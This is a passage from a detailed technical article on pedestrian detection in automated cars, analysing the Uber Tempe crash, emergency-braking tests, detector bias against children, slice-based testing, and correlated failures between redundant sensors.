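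But losing the history doesn't explain every wrong prediction. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle" while Herzberg walked nearly two metres sideways, and the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, the label stayed "other", and the software predicted that she wouldn't move. A steady label therefore led to the wrong path too, because the label was wrong. (The NTSB cautions that the path prediction also used many factors that its timeline leaves out.)

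The correct label might have been enough to save the pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which predates the NTSB's final report, claims that the system couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The final report describes a narrower fault, which is that the system could identify pedestrians but didn't assign them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted such a crossing from a person's velocity if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

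Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. It trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they had encountered some while testing. Its cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

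After that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above Uber's limit. The table gives rough estimates of what different braking would have achieved from that moment, without the one-second delay:

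| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the rate Uber adopted later) | About 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (about the most the car could do on that road) | Stops just short |

No real brakes reach full force instantly, so the last row is a theoretical limit. Removing only the one-second delay, as in the second row, would have made little difference, because at 5 metres per second cubed the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum that Uber allowed. The limit on how quickly braking could build up made the ride smoother, but it reduced the car's ability to stop at least as much as the delay did.

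The NTSB accepts that a short suppression can be reasonable in a system under development, because such a system is bound to raise false alarms. It criticizes Uber for combining the suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because this removed protection that was needed in case something else failed.

### The operator

Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking 1.2 seconds before impact. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have been too late for most people, since a surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds to press the brake. The arrangement could work only if the operator was already watching the road and noticed the pedestrian without an alert.

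The car's safety operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The NTSB thinks that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. If the driver then took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have covered 30 of those metres. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it about 15 metres short of her.

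That estimate depends on the driver seeing her as soon as the road straightened. Video from the car shows her only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, with a bicycle, from 194 metres away. The officer knew somebody would be there, so the test is stronger evidence that she was visible at that distance than that an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

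People tend to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is, which the NTSB calls *automation complacency*. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber originally put two people in each car, but cut this to one in the autumn of 2017, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to record events. The company also had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

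The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### The emergency brake that Uber had switched off

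The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car, but switched off whenever Uber's system took control.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons why Uber had disabled the Volvo system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands. Uber said that it had disabled the Volvo system to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's article on the preliminary findings, *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Both technical problems were real, but Uber later solved them by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system takes priority.

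Volvo then simulated what its system would have done. It created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 of the 20 variations for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

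This doesn't mean that the Volvo system had an 85 per cent chance of saving her, because Volvo chose the 20 variations rather than drawing them at random from what might have happened. Volvo also had an interest in the result. In each variation, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, so the simulation couldn't show whether they would have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle at night, which Uber's system failed to do.

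The car's speed of 44 mph was also close to the limit of what the Volvo system could handle. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the system's upper limit for avoiding or softening a collision with a pedestrian, and 28 mph as the most speed it could remove. That would leave the car moving at 16 mph, so a collision at under 10 mph seems optimistic unless the slowdown for the planned turn made up the difference.

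Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, a different Volvo with the same generation of equipment, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. Tempe's street lighting is also relevant because Cicchino's crash data showed a benefit from emergency braking on lit roads at night but none on unlit ones.

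In August 2018, David Zuby, the chief research officer of the IIHS, said that Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash (Claims Journal, 2018). The NTSB concluded only that it might have. The NTSB also found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced. Uber's car therefore failed the no-worse requirement for emergency braking, and its only remaining safeguard in an emergency was an operator who wasn't watching.

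### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked in an emergency even if it could only soften the impact.
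- It allowed braking to build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on during automated driving.

Uber also put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It set up a separate safety department, which it had lacked at the time of the crash.

Uber ran a September 2018 version of the new software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

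Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. The new version also included changes other than keeping the tracking history. It recognised the victim as a pedestrian so early that the test can't show whether keeping that history would have been enough if the labels had kept changing.

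Uber also reported that removing the suppression had caused no increase in false alarms at speeds of up to 25 mph. A car needs more than three times as much distance to brake from 45 mph, so it has to react to objects much further away, where detections are less certain. Uber later sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, according to BTW Media (2026).

### How much the changing labels mattered

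Uber's system could have scored well for its detection of Herzberg on the consistency measures in the previous section, because it kept detecting her even though its classification of her changed.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for such requirements and cites the Tempe crash as a case where the software failed to settle on one class. One of its example rules requires a system to classify a newly detected object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. Uber's system broke this rule at least 3.8 seconds before impact, when braking would still have prevented the crash. But the system would have obeyed the rule if it had classified Herzberg as a bicycle throughout, and it would then probably have predicted that she would ride along her lane.

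Anyone who checks a rule that limits label changes also has to track the person rather than the entries in the software's list of objects. If the software creates a new object each time it relabels the person, no object's label ever changes, and the check misses the relabeling.

Smoothing the labels over time has a similar weakness. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside lidar that gave a single object several labels in turn as its estimate of the object's size grew. The paper suggests favouring the label that has been most probable over the whole track. In its test, the most frequent label was right for 47 of the 48 objects. The exception was a cyclist who looked as narrow as a pedestrian when riding straight towards the lidar. In Tempe, the most frequent label would have been vehicle, bicycle or other,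 all of which were wrong.

Keeping the tracking history would have addressed the problem more directly, because a person's past positions don't depend on how the software classifies her. The software would also have had to give her observed sideways movement more weight than the goal it assigned her based on a wrong label. The changing labels were dangerous mainly because Uber had designed the software to rely on them so heavily when predicting movement. Even after the prediction failed, better braking or an attentive operator could have prevented her death.

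A later crash shows that a correct label isn't always enough either. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a Cruise robotaxi that had been tracking a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds when a car in the next lane hit her and threw her towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi stopped tracking her 2 seconds before it hit her too, and then classified her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. At its average speed over that distance, about 19 mph, the robotaxi would have needed 5 metres to stop with firm braking, which left less than 0.2 seconds to respond. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking when the other car hit her, 2.9 seconds before its own impact, or soon afterwards, while she was still outside its lane.

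## Detection that varies with light, clothing and the person

Uber's software failed with a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. People in unusual situations are normally a small part of a test set, so a detector can do badly with them and still have a good average. In this invented example, testers show a detector 10,000 people:

| Group | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
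| Adults by day | 8,000 | 320 | 4% |
| Adults at night | 1,700 | 136 | 8% |
| Children by day | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Children at night | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 501 | 5% |

The detector misses children at night eight times as often as people in general. These children are only 0.5 per cent of the people in the test, so they can add at most half a percentage point to the overall miss rate. Suppose an update cuts the miss rate for adults by day to 3 per cent but makes the detector miss every child at night. Total misses would fall from 501 to 451, and the overall miss rate to 4.5 per cent. A company that looked only at the overall rate would release the update and shift risk from adults to children.

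### Emergency brakes on the test track

The American motoring organisation AAA (2019) drove four midsize sedans towards pedestrian dummies on a closed course. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars hit an adult crossing the road 60 per cent of the time and a child darting out from between two parked cars 89 per cent of the time. The parked cars hid the child until late, so the second figure isn't a fair measure of how well the cars detect children. Cars that had just turned right hit a crossing adult every time. At 30 mph, the cars' systems were generally ineffective even by day, and none of them reacted to an adult at night at 25 mph.

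For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), engineers repeated the night test with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same four models. An adult dummy crossed an unlit track at walking pace in front of a car travelling at 25 mph with dipped headlights. The 2019 cars had hit the dummy in all 16 runs, whereas the newer ones avoided it in 12 of 20. The engineers also ran the test by day, and with the dummy in the reflective, fluorescent clothing that American road workers wear. The table shows how many times in five runs each car avoided the dummy:

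| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All four (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The night average of 60 per cent is a big improvement on zero, but it doesn't describe any one car well. The Camry avoided the dummy every time and the Malibu only once. The Accord's response varied between identical runs. With the dummy in ordinary clothes at night, the car twice stopped more than a metre short, once slowed to 17.5 km/h before hitting the dummy, and twice hit it at full speed without reacting.

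The Accord started to brake 11 to 12 metres from the dummy in every daytime run. At night it sometimes did not brake, and when it did, it started 6 to 10 metres away. A car needs more than 6 metres to stop from 25 mph even if it brakes at 1 g, so braking a few metres later can turn a near miss into a collision.

The Model 3 did slightly worse by day than at night. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, its automatic braking never came on. The car slowed only through regenerative braking, when the test driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning. AAA's explanation is that this slowing was enough to avoid the dummy, but the car hit it in two of the five runs, at about 26 km/h.

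The test speed is also low. More than 80 per cent of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 happened on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher, according to Streetsblog USA (2025).

### Reflective clothing

Reflective strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a pedestrian at night, as Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry found in their closed-circuit study.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a test of three 2023 cars with similar strips. An adult dummy crossed in front of each car at night while the car approached at 25 mph. The researchers varied the dummy's clothes and lit the crossing with 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the federally recommended level. A Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one run. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. With dipped headlights, these two cars reduced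 their speed by the following averages:

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, no road lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, no road lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

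Neither car slowed at all for the dummy with strips on its limbs. David Kidd, who co-wrote the study, thinks the moving strips probably confounded the sensors, but IIHS does not know why. More light didn't always help, since the CR-V slowed less for the dummy in white clothes at 20 lux than at 10.

Honda told Streetsblog USA (2025) that it would study the results of this "non-standard" testing. The CR-V had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in IIHS's standard night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a car can do well in that test and still fail to react to a road worker.

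AAA's tests of the Accord had a similar result. At night, the car reacted to the dummy in three of five runs in ordinary clothes and in none of five in high-visibility clothes. With so few runs, the three reactions would all fall among the ordinary-clothes runs about 8 per cent of the time even if the clothes made no difference. The similar result for another Honda makes chance a less likely explanation. In the combined results for all four cars, high-visibility clothing appeared to help, because the Malibu and the Model 3 did better with it.

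Newer cars do better in the standard tests. When IIHS introduced its night test, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic rating or none, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). IIHS (2026) announced that by March 2026, 45 models had earned an award that requires a "good" rating in a test covering both day and night. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clear. The redesigned CX-5 now has a good rating, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). However, the test uses dummies in dark clothes, so it doesn't show whether the car now brakes for pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

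### Age, sex and skin tone

*Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (King's College London, 2023) reports tests of eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 images. According to the university, the detectors were almost 20 per cent more accurate for adults than for children, and just over 7.5 per cent more accurate for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin.

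The revised paper supports only the first of these claims. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, report that the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap for skin tone is 0.4 points, is not statistically significant, and runs in the opposite direction, with slightly more misses for lighter skin. These are the average miss rates by day and at night:

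| Group | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day but missed women slightly more often at night, and that difference is significant. The revised figures also don't support the university's announcement that the bias against darker skin grew in low light.

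Whether skin tone affects detection is still unresolved. Li and colleagues had skin-tone labels for only one of their four datasets, in which 789 people were labelled as having darker skin. Three of the eight detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, and the other five showed no significant difference. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose affects detection, still cites earlier research that found more misses for darker skin.

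The evidence of a gap is much stronger for children. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Its size depends on how it is expressed. Faster R-CNN, one of the better detectors in the study, missed 5.2 per cent of adults and 26.1 per cent of children. PRNet, the worst, missed 44.7 and 61.3 per cent. Faster R-CNN therefore misses far fewer children than PRNet, but it misses children five times as often as adults, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. PRNet might rank higher under a rule that required equal treatment and ignored the miss rates themselves.

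All eight are research networks that anyone can download, not commercial systems, and Li and colleagues tested them on single photographs, without a tracker or lidar. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said in the university's announcement that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems and so must have the same problems. That is possible, but the team didn't test any carmaker's software, and carmakers don't publish its details.

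### Why detectors miss some people more often

One cause is a shortage of training examples. Developers train a network by adjusting it to reduce its average error over the training images. Mistakes with a rare group hardly change this average, just as they hardly change the average in the first table. In Li and colleagues' test images, only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label (about 3 per cent) are children. Training images from similar streets probably contain a similar share.

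Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had distorted their result by removing up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test set, and the gap barely changed. This rules out the imbalance in the test set as the cause, but someone would have to retrain the detectors to find out whether more children in the training data would help. Human drivers don't share this limit, since they have known children all their lives. The limit isn't physical, and developers can reduce it by collecting more images of rare groups or giving those images more weight in training.

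*Small image size* is partly physical. The height of a person in a camera image, in pixels, is

$$h = \frac{f\,H}{d}$$

where $H$ is the person's real height, $d$ the distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 35 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 50 pixels only at 22 metres. If a detector needs 50 pixels to recognise someone, a car at 50 km/h detects the child almost a second later than the adult. The automated car in the earlier example needs about 21 metres to stop, so it would stop 14 metres short of the adult but only a metre short of the child.

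The human eye also has limited resolution, but by day this seldom matters to drivers at such distances. A camera with more pixels or a longer lens could detect pedestrians from further away, but more pixels require more computing and a longer lens narrows the view. Li and colleagues suspect that size explains much of the gap for children, because both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. But they didn't compare children with adults who appear the same size in the image, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of scarce training examples.

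*Low contrast* means that a person is about as bright as the background. At night, a dark coat reflects little of the headlights' beam, so little light from it reaches a driver's eye or a camera. AAA warned in 2019 that even new headlights don't give drivers enough light to react to someone in the road. But at moderate speeds, current emergency brakes can do much better than the worst results suggest. On an unlit track with dipped headlights, the Forester stopped for the dummy in black every time, while the CR-V didn't slow at all.

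*Occlusion* occurs when something hides all or part of a person. Neither a driver nor a camera can see a child completely hidden by a van, and the only remedy is to slow down beforehand, which is the planner's function. Drivers and networks differ more when a person is partly hidden. A driver who sees a head moving above a car's bonnet knows there is a body underneath, but a network must have learned this from examples. Li and colleagues excluded anyone who was more than slightly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, so detection is harder on real streets than in their test.

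A detector can be far worse at night than by day and still meet the "no worse" requirement, if human drivers are even worse at night. When the pedestrian wore reflective strips, the CR-V and the CX-5 did clearly worse than human drivers, because neither car slowed down.

### Testing by slices

To find such weaknesses, testers divide their data into *slices*, named subsets such as night scenes or crowds, and score each one separately. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (2026), by Hüger of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, sets out a way to choose the slices. RISC stands for "Risk-Informed Slice Coverage".

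He first asked a language model for 15 to 25 conditions in which a camera in German city traffic might miss pedestrians. He then reviewed the list by hand and kept six that simple software can recognise. An image counts as a night scene, for example, if its average brightness is low and many of its pixels are dark. The model had also suggested people at crossings, but he dropped that slice because the software couldn't identify it reliably. Each slice receives a weight according to

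$$w \propto \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{overreliance}}{\text{detectability}}$$

Severity is how bad a miss could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is where the car will drive. Overreliance is the risk that a good average leads people to trust the system too much in that condition. Dividing by detectability gives more weight to conditions in which people are hard to detect. The weights are based on judgement rather than measurement. The highest, 0.23, goes to people close to vehicles, who may be partly hidden. Night gets 0.19, small or distant people 0.15, glare 0.11, crowds 0.08 and blur 0.05.

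An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. An image of a distant crowd beside a parked car scores 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.23, or 0.46. Testers examine the highest-scoring images first. Hüger used this method to select 200 of 1,000 images. Of those 200, 98.5 per cent belonged to at least one slice and contained at least one pedestrian the detector missed, compared with 34 per cent of 200 random images.

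This comparison makes the method look better than it is. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and so couldn't count. Random selection would therefore average only about 37 per cent even if the detector missed someone in all the remaining images. The detector, a very small version of YOLO, also missed 95.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the random images and 87.3 per cent in the selected ones. It did so badly everywhere that the experiment can't show which conditions are dangerous.

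Three of the slices (small people, crowds and people near vehicles) have a further problem, because the software identifies them from the detector's own output. If the detector misses a child entirely, the software can't use that child to assign the image to any of these slices. Hüger acknowledges this overlap and presents the results as a demonstration of the method, not as a measure of how good the detector is.

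The more useful part of RISC may be its reporting rule. Testers report every result, but state explicitly which slices contain too little data to support a conclusion. In Hüger's experiment, night was one of them, with only two images in 1,000. He sets no minimum number, but a standard calculation gives an idea. If a detector misses nobody among $n$ independent people, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

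$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector misses nobody in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 78 per cent for two people, 14 per cent for 20 and 1 per cent for 300. The people have to be independent, so 300 successive frames of one child count for little more than a single child.

Small slices can also hide a real difference. Li and colleagues report that in rain, three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer missed significantly more children than adults, and they suggest that rain may slightly reduce the bias. But the average gap between the miss rates for children and adults across all eight detectors was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests that the rainy images contained only about 20 children. With so few, even a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance,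 so the lack of significance is not evidence that rain makes detection fairer.

Combinations of conditions make the shortage worse. The Accord avoided the dummy in all ten daytime runs and in five of the ten runs with high-visibility clothing. Its complete failure is visible only when the night runs with high-visibility clothing are counted separately. Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations, so 1,000 images would provide about 16 for each, if testers could spread them evenly. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which combinations matter and collect data for those. None of Hüger's six slices covers clothing or age, so a detector could pass all of them and still miss a road worker in reflective strips.

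## Backup sensors and detectors that fail together

A camera can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at night, but lidar supplies its own light and radar doesn't need any. Automated cars usually carry several kinds of sensor, and Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that the accuracy of any single detector is therefore a poor guide to the car's safety. Weast worked on automated-vehicle standards at Intel and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. How far he is right depends on how often the detectors miss the same people.

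### Separate channels and how to combine them

Many designs merge camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the scene. Weast objects that software built to rely on all three may fail when one stops working, for example when mud covers the front camera. He proposes two *channels*, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each would have its own software and be good enough to drive the car alone.

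Sensor channels only partly back each other up. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a backup by the failures it covers, not by the number of sensors. A second camera helps when mud covers the first lens, but not when the street is dark. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes that radar is largely immune to poor light. However, radar barely registers the speed of someone walking at right angles to its beam.

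The car also needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree. Suppose it has three channels, and each misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty stretches of road. If their mistakes are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one channel only | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if any of the three reports a pedestrian | 0.0001% | 3% |
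| Brake if at least two of the three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Braking when any channel detects a pedestrian almost eliminates missed pedestrians but triples needless braking. Weast regards false alarms as mainly uncomfortable if the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but many don't, so braking hard for nothing can cause a crash. Braking when most channels detect a pedestrian reduces both kinds of mistake, which is why *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses this rule for a fallback that takes over when the main driving software hasn't responded enough. The framework still requires developers to build each channel to the full safety standard, because every channel's detections remain uncertain.

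Two channels can't produce a majority when they disagree. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), which tested voting between two neural networks, treats disagreement as a third outcome, "undecided". Braking hard in every undecided case amounts to the "brake if any" rule, while ignoring these cases means missing every pedestrian that either channel misses.

Gentle braking eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections here, as it does with a single detector's confidence threshold. The car could slow gently when one channel reports a pedestrian and brake hard when both do. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that engineers tune emergency brakes for extremely few false alarms, which causes more missed detections, and that if a system braked earlier and more smoothly, they could tune it to miss less.

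*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort brake that is separate from the main driving system. In simulations of objects crossing the car's path, it commanded braking in 76 per cent of the collisions that braking could have avoided (26,276 of 34,663). It also braked in 1.1 per cent of the trials where no braking was needed. This false-alarm rate is low partly because the system waits for several urgent scans in a row before braking.

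A braking system that fails to prevent one in four avoidable collisions would be unacceptable as a car's only brake. As a backup, it could prevent about three-quarters of the collisions that the main system doesn't, but only if the two systems tend to fail in different situations.

### The effect of correlated misses

The *correlation* between two detectors' misses, written ρ, measures how strongly they go together. It is 0 if a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same people. If each detector misses a pedestrian with probability $p$, both miss her with probability

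$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

If each detector misses a pedestrian 1 per cent of the time ($p = 0.01$) and the misses are independent, both miss her 0.01 per cent of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss her about 0.31 per cent of the time. When one detector misses her, the other then has about a 31 per cent chance of missing her too, instead of 1 per cent.

Dependent errors weaken a majority vote even more. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for such errors. If every pair of channels in the table above has a correlation of 0.3, this model gives a miss rate of 0.14 per cent for "brake if any" and 0.63 per cent for "brake if most". The majority vote therefore prevents little more than a third of a single channel's misses. It also lets through 0.63 per cent of false alarms,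 for the same reason.

Weast's case for two channels depends on them failing independently. He supposes that each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, and multiplies the two rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. But if the channels' failures have a correlation of only 0.01, the joint rate rises to one in about a million hours, which falls short of his target of one in 10 million. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to one in about 33,000 hours. Weast's figure for human drivers is one injury crash in 50,000 hours, so if every joint failure caused such a crash, the car would be worse than the driver it replaces.

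The assumption that sensors make errors independently goes back at least to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which aims for one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours. To avoid testing for that long, it relies on pairs of sensors with "completely non-correlated errors".

### The Wuppertal experiments

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same images. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. They varied whether the networks in each pair had the same training images, the same number of layers, and the same method for setting their random starting values. They tried each of the eight combinations ten times.

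The number of layers and the starting values made almost no difference. Only separate training images clearly lowered the correlation between the networks' errors. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the Wuppertal results:

| Task and training images | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same images | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate images | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
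| Photographs, same images | 0.73–0.74 | 72% | 23% |
| Photographs, separate images | 0.65–0.66 | 66% | 26% |

Networks trained on separate images had less correlated errors, but each was also less accurate. For letters, the two effects cancelled out, and for photographs, the pair failed together slightly more often. Low correlation is therefore not a useful goal in itself, because safety depends on how often both detectors are wrong.

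They also tried to train two letter-reading networks to make different mistakes, by adding a penalty whenever one network leaned towards the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation between their mistakes to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy fell from about 91 to 72 per cent.

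Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Each network alone was right for 70 to 82 per cent of the digits, and at least one of the five was right for 97 per cent. If their errors had been independent, that last figure would have been very close to 100 per cent.

Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another far more than five views of a digit do. Their networks were tiny and often wrong, so the correlations could be quite different for detectors that rarely fail.

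### What cameras and lidar miss together

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of them found each object. Both found 28.4 per cent of the pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7 per cent, only the lidar detector found 20.8 per cent, and both missed 37.1 per cent. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed 29.4 per cent. The correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.31.

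Combining the two sensors clearly helps, since the camera detector alone missed 57.9 per cent of pedestrians and the lidar detector 50.8 per cent. But the benefit shrinks with distance. These are the figures for objects of all kinds, with the correlation calculated from the counts:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
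| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Misses by the camera and lidar detectors are closest to independent within 10 metres, which is too close for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop in time. Distance makes detection harder for both sensors, because a more distant object covers fewer pixels and produces fewer laser returns.

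The miss rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues score single frames, include partly hidden objects, and require a detector's box to overlap the true one by 30 per cent when seen from above. In some of the misses, therefore, the detector probably found the person but placed the box slightly wrongly. The relative findings are more robust than the absolute rates. For instance, with weaker camera detectors, pedestrians were still more likely than cars to be found only by the camera.

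They had no measurements of lighting for individual objects, so their data can't show how much lidar helps in the dark. The physics favours Weast here. Darkness affects a camera far more than a lidar or radar, so a camera's miss rate at night greatly overstates the risk from a car that has all three. Other causes affect several channels at once:

- **Occlusion.** A lidar can't detect a child behind a parked van any more than a camera can.
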